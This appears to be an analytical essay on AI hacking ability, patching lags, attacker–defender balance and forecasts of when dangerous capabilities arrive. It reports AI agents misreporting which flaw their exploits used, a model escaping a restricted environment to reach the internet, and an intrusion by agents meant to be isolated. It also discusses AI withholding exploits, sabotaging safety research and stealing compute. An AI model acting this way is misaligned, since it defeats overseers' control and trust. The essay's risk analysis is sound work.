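The agents then built working exploits for 948 separate vulnerabilities and drafted a patch for each. The exploits give anyone with an ordinary account full control of the machine, but they don't let an attacker in from the internet. The whole run cost $1.2 million, or $1,279 per exploit.

| Step | What AI has sped up | What stays slow |
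|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | Agents produce thousands of candidates in hours | Very little |
| Verify it | Agents trigger the flaw on a test machine | People check the severity and whether it is a real security problem |
| Write a fix | Agents draft a patch | Maintainers make sure the patch breaks nothing else |
| Release it | Some companies ship many more fixes at once | Testing and coordination with other projects |
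| Install it | Almost nothing | Every user has to update, and some machines can't easily stop |

People still have to check the agents' work. In an early run, the agents claimed 200 exploits that gave full control, but reviewers found that 20 of them used a different flaw from the assigned one. The mistake would matter little to an attacker, who would have control either way, but a maintainer who relied on the agents' account could fix the wrong flaw.

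Even with the same skill, writing a fix is also harder than writing an exploit, because a fix has to work for every user without breaking anything they rely on, while an exploit only has to work on the attacker's target. OpenAI's agents wrote 948 patches, but Infobae's *OpenAI gastó USD 1,2 millones en agentes de IA para hallar fallas* (2026) points out that these are proposals for the maintainers to judge.

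Releasing a fix can also help attackers, who can compare the new version with the old one to see what changed. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview can build exploits for flaws that are public but not yet widely patched. OpenAI expects that even weaker models may be able to build exploits once a flaw is public, according to Cybernews' *OpenAI’s agent uncovers 1K Linux kernel flaws, saving millions of dollars*.

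If an attacker needs one day after a patch is released to build an exploit, and a typical hospital takes 30 days to install the patch, that hospital is exposed for 29 days. Finding the flaw faster doesn't shorten this period. OpenAI advises treating any out-of-date machine as one that a well-resourced attacker can already control.

### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing is the largest attempt so far to give defenders a head start. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could fix it before others had a similar model. Within a month, these partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's initial update, published on 22 May.

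Organisations that repair their own code have made the most progress. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Businesses using Anthropic's publicly available security tool with the weaker Opus 4.7 patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, without having to persuade an outside maintainer to act.

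Fixes have come much more slowly in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic has scanned more than a thousand of these projects itself. By November, it had claimed 37,966 findings but made only 7,349 public and marked 217 as fixed, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Since September, it had added nearly 12,000 findings but marked only 15 more as fixed.

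These figures make maintainers look slower than they are, because most of the findings had never reached them. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger in September, when the company claimed 26,153 findings. The ledger listed only 2,736 of these and marked 202 as fixed. Anthropic had passed on about a tenth of its findings to maintainers, who had fixed about 9% of those they received, excluding any that Anthropic had withdrawn or marked as duplicates. The true share may be higher, since Anthropic claimed 421 fixes on its own dashboard, a discrepancy Garrity couldn't explain.

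The main delay comes before a report is sent, when people check whether each finding is real and how serious it is. Maintainers then take an average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw, and some have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. The backlog is less alarming than its size suggests, because Claude rated 91.5% of one set of findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3% of the same set.

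Glasswing's partners report much larger numbers, with at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities found between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* adds that the data come from only 33 organisations and that more than 9,300 patches have been released. That is roughly one patch for every 14 vulnerabilities, counting those Anthropic found itself, although one patch can close several. In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier doubts the project's claims because Anthropic withholds so much of the data.

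The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 organisations also rose sharply that spring, though Epoch AI warns that extra spending may explain the rise. If so, defenders without Glasswing's funding can't expect the same results.

### Do the flaws run out?

Defenders would eventually win the race if software had only a limited number of flaws that AI could find. Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability in the library curl, which suggests that a small, heavily audited program can come close to running out of such flaws. When Anthropic's scanning service later sent more reports to curl's maintainers, they decided that 19 of 34 did not describe vulnerabilities.

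Larger programs still have many vulnerabilities left to find. In July, OpenAI searched the Linux kernel with GPT-5.6 Sol and built exploits for 166 vulnerabilities. In October, it used the same research tool with a newer model, GPT-6 Cyber, and built exploits for 948, according to Clubic's *OpenAI lance GPT-6 Cyber pour traquer les failles et tester leur exploitation*. Developers had spent the three months in between making the kernel more secure. OpenAI's researchers also used GPT-6 Cyber to find the 81 serious Firefox flaws that earlier models had missed.

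Reducing the code that an attacker can reach helps, but less than one might hope. Infobae reports that OpenAI also tried the agents on a version of Linux with less exposed code. They built 21 exploits for about $33,000, or roughly $1,570 each, only a little more than in the main run. Google's reward programme for such exploits, kernelCTF, had accepted 26 in 2026.

The maintainers have responded quickly in both cases. Mozilla has fixed more than 60 of the new Firefox flaws, according to Hardwareluxx's *OpenAI meldet 948 Wege zu Root-Rechten unter Linux*. By the time OpenAI finished its ten-day scan and review of the kernel, the Linux maintainers had fixed 61 of the 948 vulnerabilities and were preparing patches for another 43. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* quotes Linux creator Linus Torvalds, who wrote on 8 November that "fixes are now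 coming in faster than the new reports", which he said "sounds lovely if true".

### What attackers gain

AI also gives hacking skill to people who had none. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes two rounds of tests in which the research organisation RAND used the same capture-the-flag challenges. In the earlier round, novices and more technical users had eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and participants almost never solved the harder challenges.

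In 2026, the researchers gave the challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and people stepped in only when a process stopped responding.

The comparison suggests that a novice could now do the same, but doesn't prove it, because the researchers ran the second round themselves. That round also used newer models, and it replaced chatbots, which only advise the person carrying out the attack, with agents, which carry it out themselves. Either change could account for much of the improvement.

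Opus 4.6 also almost never managed to turn Firefox flaws into working exploits, so these challenges must have been much easier than attacking an up-to-date browser. The immediate danger is to unpatched machines. Sperisen and colleagues think novices can probably exploit many of those already, or will be able to very soon. In one test, a model saved time and money by using progress a different model had left on the target. A system only partly repaired after an attack may therefore be especially easy to attack again.

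Refusals and access rules can keep such users away from the best closed models, but not from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's filters. AISI estimates that open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks. By that estimate, an open-weight model with Mythos Preview's hacking skill was due between August and November 2026. At the end of that period, Anthropic's ledger showed only 217 open-source fixes. AISI's estimate comes from test tasks, though, and open-weight models may be further behind in real intrusions.

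Evidence from actual attacks is harder to interpret. Google's threat researchers found that the number of vulnerabilities disclosed each month more than doubled during 2026, and that the number attackers exploited rose similarly. This suggests faster discovery hasn't yet put defenders ahead, although the figures don't show how much of the exploitation involved AI. VulnCheck knows of attacks on only two of the 442 recorded vulnerabilities that it credits Anthropic with finding. That is encouraging, but victims don't always notice an attack, and defenders heard about these flaws first.

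### Attack or defence in the long run?

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more than attackers once the software industry has adjusted, after a transition that "may be tumultuous". They compare AI with fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until it crashes. Fuzzers are now a standard defensive tool, although some people feared they would mostly help attackers, and attackers did use them. The same could happen with AI if programmers use it to remove flaws before they release new code. Users would then not need to install fixes for those flaws.

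This argument is strongest for new software and much weaker for old equipment that nobody updates. Anthropic also has an obvious interest in believing that its product will make the world safer.

*Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes conditions that could favour attackers instead. One is the cost of running the best models. A defender has to check all of its software, while an attacker can search a small part and stop at the first useful flaw. Based on OpenAI's Linux run, a defender who wanted to find all 948 exploits would have to pay $1.2 million, while an attacker who could search at the same average cost might get one for about $1,300.

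However, everyone who uses Linux benefits from the same repairs, so $1.2 million is very little to pay for a safer kernel. Withers's argument applies better to software a company writes for itself, because nobody else will pay to check it. He notes that the price of any given level of AI ability has fallen at least tenfold a year, so defenders may be able to afford last year's best model everywhere, but not this year's.

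Withers also expects attackers to benefit from being more willing to accept mistakes. If a hospital lets an AI install its own repairs and one of them shuts down the X-ray system, patients suffer. A criminal whose exploit crashes the same system may try again. The risk of such harm makes defenders slower to hand over control, even when their models are equally good.

Withers's third concern is speed. A sophisticated attack can take months to prepare, so it is hard for a government to time one to coincide with a military operation. An AI that did all the preparation itself could remove that delay. Defenders gain speed too, because AI can watch a whole network at once and respond immediately. They can also share what they learn more openly than criminals can. Seven months before Mythos Preview, Withers thought that AI still slightly favoured defenders. He gave more space to the opposite case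 because it would matter more, not because the evidence for it was stronger.

Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron also see a risk that AI will tip the balance towards attackers. In Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, they say defenders could catch up if organisations used AI to find and patch flaws in the software they run without waiting for the vendor. Fixes would then be available much sooner. But someone would have to decide who is responsible when an organisation's own patch breaks a product, and the three call the whole prospect speculation.

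### A private lead of some months

The claim that defenders have the skill too is least true of a developer's newest model, because everyone else has to test their software with something weaker until the developer shares it. Suppose the Linux maintainers had fixed all 166 vulnerabilities that OpenAI's July model could exploit. At least 782 of the 948 that the October run produced would still have been open.

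The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* reports that 588 of the 948 were previously unknown, so others had found the remaining 360, or 38%, without OpenAI's new model. From January 2027, Anthropic will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them instead of 90, because another model is increasingly likely to find them too, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026).

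A secret stock of exploits therefore loses value quickly, but it can take a long time to become worthless. If 588 flaws remained and defenders found and fixed half of those left each month, there would still be about nine after six months, and an attacker with an ordinary account on a Linux machine needs only one. A developer that kept its better model could also look for new flaws as the old ones were fixed.

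How long a developer's lead lasts depends on how fast it and its rivals are improving. If one developer's research moves twice as fast as everyone else's, its lead grows by a month of ordinary progress every month. METR found that Anthropic's research was moving nearly twice as fast as it had in the past, but Anthropic gained much less on its rivals, so there is no evidence that any developer's lead grew by a month every month in 2026.

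A developer can use its lead to protect other people, as Anthropic did with Glasswing and OpenAI did by sending hundreds of reports and patches to the Linux maintainers. But reporting a flaw means giving up the exploit, so a developer that wanted power would stay silent. So would a thief who had stolen the model, or a model pursuing its own aims. Outsiders could not easily tell that anyone was withholding exploits.

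Defenders could still stop an attacker with a large lead in finding and exploiting flaws. They can disconnect machines, restore backups and look for unusual activity without knowing which flaw the attacker used, and GPT-6 Astra was barely better at avoiding detection than its predecessor. Each use of a secret exploit also risks revealing it. Hugging Face disclosed the July intrusion within days, but only after the agents had gained access.

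## How does bundling change the time before other dangers arrive?

Bundling shortens the time between AI becoming able to do research and gaining another dangerous ability, because it has less left to learn. Hacking ability probably arrives at the same time as research ability or before it. Persuasion, biology and manufacturing have less to do with programming, so research skill makes those abilities arrive sooner mainly by speeding up AI progress as a whole.

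### A simple model of the gap

Suppose a single score could rank every AI, as Epoch AI's general index tries to do, and each ability became dangerous at a known score. Then

gap = (level needed for ability X − level needed for research) ÷ (yearly progress × research acceleration)

The first bracket is how far AI still has to go after reaching the research level, and the second is its speed. The levels in the table below are invented, with research set at 100. The speed before any acceleration is 15 points a year, close to the real trend of Epoch AI's index.

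| Ability | Invented level | Research acceleration | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 110 | None | 8 months |
| Persuasion | 110 | 2 | 4 months |
| Hacking | 95 | None | −4 months |

In this example, hacking became dangerous four months before AI reached the research level. Later acceleration can't change that, because AI covered those five points at the old speed.

Bundling reduces how much further AI must improve before other dangers arrive, whereas acceleration makes it improve faster. If programming practice also taught AI to persuade, so that persuasion became dangerous at 104 instead of 110, the gap without acceleration would fall from 8 months to about 3.

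The acceleration probably won't stay constant during the gap. If progress is twice as fast for the first five points and four times as fast for the next five, persuasion arrives after 3 months instead of 4. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would stop further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. But METR also warned, in a passage quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, that its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail.

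Small errors in the levels can greatly change the estimated gap. A forecaster who puts research 5 points too low and persuasion 5 points too high will estimate a gap of 16 months when the true gap is 8.

The acceleration must also be in the same kind of progress that the score measures. METR's estimate for Anthropic, roughly a doubling, is in index points and can go straight into the formula. AI 2027's figures cover only algorithmic progress, meaning better use of the same computing power. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an essay by a member of the scenario's team, attributes about half of AI progress since 2020 to algorithms. If computing power keeps growing as before, doubling the pace of algorithmic progress makes overall progress 1.5 times as fast, so the 8-month gap shrinks to about 5 months instead of 4.

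### When one scale isn't enough

The model's main assumption is that one number measures every ability, so an AI that scores 110 can do everything that requires a lower score. If that is false, each ability needs its own scale and its own rate of progress. The gap is then the time until AI reaches the dangerous level of ability X, minus the time until it reaches the research level.

For example, suppose AI needs 10 more points on a hacking scale and gains 20 a year, so it gets there in 6 months. It also needs 20 more points on a research scale and gains 15 a year, so it gets there in 16 months. The hacking ability arrives 10 months before the research ability (a gap of −10 months), even though neither helps the other.

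When capabilities are measured on separate scales, one can also jump suddenly. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of trend on Epoch AI's hacking index. After a jump like that, a forecaster who had expected dangerous hacking four months after research skill would have to expect it three months before.

Even hacking may need more than one scale, since models have improved much faster at breaking into systems than at avoiding detection. Models could therefore become able to attack small companies before they reach superhuman coding skill, but able to attack an organisation with a good security team only afterwards.

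### Which abilities still have a gap?

Hacking is the clearest case of an ability that arrives at the same time as superhuman coding or earlier, at least against weak targets. According to *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), AISI, much like Anthropic, has suggested that hacking skill may be a by-product of gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding.

Operating a computer by typed commands probably has no gap either, since an AI must do it to run experiments. Long office tasks may still have one, since a model that codes well can lose track of them.

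Persuasion depends much less on programming. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* treats it as an ordinary skill that some people learn faster than others, and weakly predicts that AI will surpass the best of them. It argues that the most charismatic person alive is only the best of a few billion, and that it would be a strange coincidence if that person had also reached the limit of what is possible. This argument doesn't establish when AI will surpass human persuaders. An AI that spends its training fixing code gets almost no practice at changing people's minds, so the wait for superhuman persuasion shortens mainly if faster research speeds up progress on all capabilities.

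An unbundled ability can still arrive early. On AISI's biology questions, experts with a PhD or equivalent experience scored 38%, and the best models now do far better. If answering such questions were dangerous in itself, biology would already have a negative gap, for reasons that have little to do with programming. But AISI says that knowledge alone falls far short of the help a PhD researcher gives in a laboratory. Models have also made considerable progress at writing lab protocols and working out why an experiment failed.

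Manufacturing needs an extra term in the formula, because factories take time to build however skilled the designer is. Suppose the necessary design skill is 10 points above the research level and the factory takes a year to build. The total wait is 20 months without acceleration and 16 months if AI research goes twice as fast, a saving of only one fifth.

How long the building would take is disputed. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* gives the example of Willow Run, an American factory that was producing a bomber every hour three years after the government asked Ford to build it. The AI 2027 scenario assumes a superintelligent AI could manage a comparable industrial change in one year, and the essay is sceptical of this.

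### The AI 2027 hacking forecast

In Dean's April 2025 forecast, the leading company's research acceleration rises from 2 to 25 between December 2026 and August 2027, and its hacking horizon rises from 5 hours to 400 hours.

He measures the horizon in hours worked by a five-person team, so 400 hours represents 2,000 hours of individual work, or what 250 top hackers could do in an eight-hour day. The AI also has to solve half of the tasks using no more time or money than the team.

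The 5-hour figure comes from Cybench, which Dean expected AI to master by December 2026. The fastest team took 25 hours on the hardest Cybench task. Dean divides this by five because contest tasks are always solvable, while a real attacker may have to try about five approaches before one works. He also assumes that solving all the contest tasks corresponds to solving about half of real ones, because contests state the goal clearly.

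Beyond that point, the forecast relies on Dean's assumed correlation between hacking skill and research acceleration. In his table, the hacking horizon slightly more than triples each time the acceleration doubles. The horizon doubles about every five months until December 2026, but about every two weeks by the end of 2027.

A weaker link would not change the dates much. If the horizon only doubled whenever the acceleration doubled, it would reach 400 hours at an acceleration of 160, which the forecast puts around October 2027, two months later than Dean's date. Once research is moving this fast, even abilities that depend on it weakly arrive soon afterwards.

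Tying the hacking horizon to research acceleration has a more basic problem, because acceleration measures how fast research is moving, while the horizon measures how well the models can hack. If a company kept its acceleration at 5 for a year, it would make five years' worth of algorithmic progress, and its models would surely be better hackers at the end. But if the horizon depended strictly on acceleration, it would not change. Dean uses acceleration to gauge how capable the models are, which makes sense only while both are rising.

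#### Comparing the forecast with measurements

Measurements of cyber time horizons allow a rough check. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) reports that the best models of June 2025 had a 50% horizon of 6 minutes, and that the horizon was doubling about every five months. According to The Decoder, Lyptus Research found a horizon of roughly three hours for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February 2026, with a budget of two million tokens. A third-party summary of that study, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, adds that GPT-5.3-Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the researchers reran the tasks it had failed with ten million tokens.

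AISI's 20-hour range, "The Last Ones", is the closest thing to a measurement for longer attacks. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and cybersecurity, reports that by July 2026 the strongest closed models completed it in six or seven out of ten attempts.

The forecasts in the table below assume steady exponential growth between Dean's dates. The third column shows his team hours multiplied by five, a conversion he also uses.

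| Date | Dean's forecast, team of five | In hours of individual work | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 22 minutes | 1.9 hours | 6 minutes |
| February 2026 | 1.1 hours | 5.6 hours | 3 to 10.5 hours, depending on the token budget |
| July 2026 | 2.4 hours | 12 hours | One 20-hour attack, completed 60% to 70% of the time |

Much of hacking's apparent catch-up with the forecast comes from differences between the measurements, which put it well behind in mid-2025, about on schedule in early 2026 and perhaps ahead by July. If Peters's 6 minutes had doubled every five months, it would have reached about 18 minutes by February 2026, a tenth of what Lyptus found. Peters also gave models only one attempt at each task, while Dean allows up to ten submissions.

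Dean forecasts the abilities of a company's best internal model, but most measurements are of released models, so they may understate what companies had. They may also overstate how well models do on the real hacking tasks he means, which are harder than most test tasks. "The Last Ones" is a single undefended network, so results on it can't establish a success rate across all 20-hour attacks.

Any measured horizon also depends heavily on the token budget the tester sets. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens on its cyber ranges, 40 times the limit it uses to calculate horizons, and thinks performance would still improve beyond that.

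The comparison is cleaner on Cybench, where Dean predicted that the best internal model would score 80% by December 2025 and Irregular reported 82% that November.

Research acceleration also seems to be on schedule or ahead. Mowshowitz says METR's result for Anthropic is several months ahead of AI 2027, and a rough conversion supports him. METR's best guess is that by October 2026, AI had made Anthropic's overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. If algorithms supply half of all progress, then AI had made algorithmic progress about 2.4 times as fast, a level Dean forecast for January 2027.

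None of this confirms the correlation. Dean's forecast relies on it only after AI has solved all of Cybench, which he predicts will happen in December 2026, so the real test comes in 2027. If research acceleration rises to 5 while the hacking horizon keeps doubling every five months, the assumption is wrong.

Some people who track the AI 2027 scenario think hacking is already ahead of the other abilities. FutureSearch compares Mythos Preview with Agent-2, the model due at the start of 2027 in that scenario. About nine months before that date, Anthropic's researchers told Mythos Preview to try to break out of a restricted environment, and it got internet access and emailed a researcher.

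*AI 2027 tracker*, which checks 53 of the scenario's predictions, concludes that risks are arriving before the raw abilities expected to produce them. It cites a February 2026 grading in which two of AI 2027's authors put measurable progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. Early hacking and late general progress would together make the gap negative. But METR's later estimate suggests that research acceleration has since caught up with the scenario, at least at Anthropic.

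### Less time to use AI for safety work

If AI becomes useful for research before it becomes dangerous, developers can have it work on safety in the meantime. *Some thoughts on automating alignment research*, an essay by an employee of the funder Open Philanthropy, describes how this might go well. A cautious developer that is ahead of its rivals stops making its AI more capable just before it becomes dangerous. It then has every copy of the AI work on alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend. The essay roughly estimates that each month of lead would provide as much work as more than ten thousand human researchers would do in over a year, though its author "more-or-less made up" one of the figures behind this estimate.

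The plan requires people to recognise both real progress on alignment and dangerous actions, such as an attempt to hack the servers. Bundling makes dangerous actions much harder to recognise, because the AI doing the alignment work is also an excellent hacker. According to the essay, nobody knows whether the helpful abilities or the dangerous ones will come first.

But a dangerous AI may still be usable. The essay distinguishes abilities that are dangerous only if handled carelessly from those that remain dangerous even when a cautious developer uses the best available safeguards. An AI that can break into a small company's network belongs in the first group if its developer can keep it isolated. The time for safety work runs out only when the AI can defeat that isolation, which may be much later. However, the Hugging Face incident is a reason not to count on a long delay, because OpenAI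 had meant to keep those agents isolated too.

Careless people are already getting closer to having the necessary skill available to them. *Sovereign by necessity?* describes a joint British and American government test of Kimi K3, an open-weight model, in July 2026. The model completed "The Last Ones", a 32-step test, once in ten attempts. It reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. Other people's models may therefore already be causing harm while a cautious developer still has time left with its own.

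The time for safety work also depends on when AI becomes good at that work, which could be after it becomes good at making AI more capable. In *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, Jan Wehner rated five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research on how much AI could speed them up. The ratings combine seven factors, including how clear the feedback is, how much the work depends on insight, and whether computing power limits it. Capabilities research averaged 6.45 out of 10 and safety research 5.21, so he expects most areas of capabilities research to become ten times as fast before safety research does.

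The ratings are judgements, partly by Wehner and partly by chatbots, and he asks readers to take the conclusions lightly. Two of his factors nearly cancel out, because capabilities research has much clearer feedback than safety research but also depends more on computing power, which extra AI workers can't supply. The result therefore depends mostly on smaller factors, such as safety research's greater need for insight and the risk that a misaligned AI would sabotage that research.

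If he is right, the order could be worse than in the simple model. Suppose hacking stays at 95 and research at 100, but AI becomes good at safety research only at 110. Getting from 95 to 100 takes four months, and getting from 100 to 110 at double speed takes another four. For those eight months, developers would have an AI that hacks dangerously well but can't yet do much of the safety work.

Wehner suggests that companies could change the order by using each new model only for safety research for its first month. Anthropic has a shorter version of this rule, under which a new frontier model may not work on its successors for 14 days, except for safety research.

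### Can hacking speed up research?

Hacking could also shorten the gap for other abilities by giving AI more computing power, which AI researchers need to test their ideas. An AI could break into a data centre, use the machines for experiments, and develop a better model that is also better at hacking.

Stolen computing power probably makes little difference to a large developer. Suppose research speed grows with the square root of computing power, and the developer's AI steals an extra 10%. Research then moves about 5% faster, which shortens a four-month gap by about six days. The owners of the machines may notice that their own work has slowed, and scattered computers are poorly suited to training a large model. Stolen computing power matters much more to an AI that has escaped from its developer and has none of its own.

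Stealing someone else's research would save far more time. A company six months behind the leader could catch up in a day by copying the leader's model. *Some thoughts on automating alignment research* warns that a cautious developer would lose its whole lead this way, and would mainly have sped up careless rivals. Bundling makes this more likely because the same progress that makes a model worth stealing also makes rivals' models better at stealing it.

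Dean considers sabotage, which slows rivals instead of speeding up the attacker. In his forecast, the leading American company slows its Chinese rival by 2% in December 2026 and by 40% a year later, when its hacking horizon is 50 times as long. The ten participants in his forecasting session thought an attacker would need a horizon about 23 times as long to gain an extra month's lead within three months. If horizons double every five months, that developer would have to be nearly two years ahead, and few real leads are that large.

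### Earlier warnings and earlier security

If hacking becomes dangerous first, people get a warning before other dangers arrive. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* argues that AI hacking will frighten people before AI-assisted biological weapons do, because AI is improving especially fast at coding, hacking needs no laboratory supplies, and there are more hackers than would-be terrorists. Governments would then have to deal with AI security early, and might already have rules in place when AI could help make such weapons.

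This works only if people notice the attacks. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports the view of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that current models' attacks tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. But the attacks will probably become quieter as models improve, so an absence of detected incidents would not mean that the danger had passed.

The events of 2026 give the argument some support. After that year's hacking incidents, Dario Amodei called for all the leading AI companies to slow down voluntarily. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. The warnings therefore persuaded several developers that could have gained from ignoring them.

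*My Takeaways From AI 2027* anticipated part of this difficulty. Evidence of what AI can do in cyberwarfare can lead to tighter security, but it can also speed up the race, because a government that sees it may become less willing to slow down and let a rival's AI get ahead.

A hacking scare also prepares people for some dangers better than others. Limits on who can use a model, monitoring of what it does and outside testing would all help against misuse in biology, but faster software patching would not. None of these measures would help much against an AI that persuades people through ordinary conversation.

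Developers have their own reason to improve security early. In a comment on *The Checklist*, a proposed plan for AI safety, one reader argues that any AI that makes capabilities research more than five times as fast must be secure against attacks by well-funded states, and objects that the plan seems to leave this level of security until later. Bundling strengthens the objection, because anyone who steals an AI that can do research also gets one that can hack. It also gives developers a reason to act before research reaches that speed, as Anthropic did by delaying its next training run.

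Whether an early warning helps depends on how long security takes to build. In the invented example, dangerous hacking comes four months before the research level. If strong security takes a year to build and a developer starts only when hacking becomes dangerous, the developer finishes eight months after its AI reaches the research level. At double speed, the AI gains 20 points in those eight months and passes the level for dangerous persuasion halfway through.
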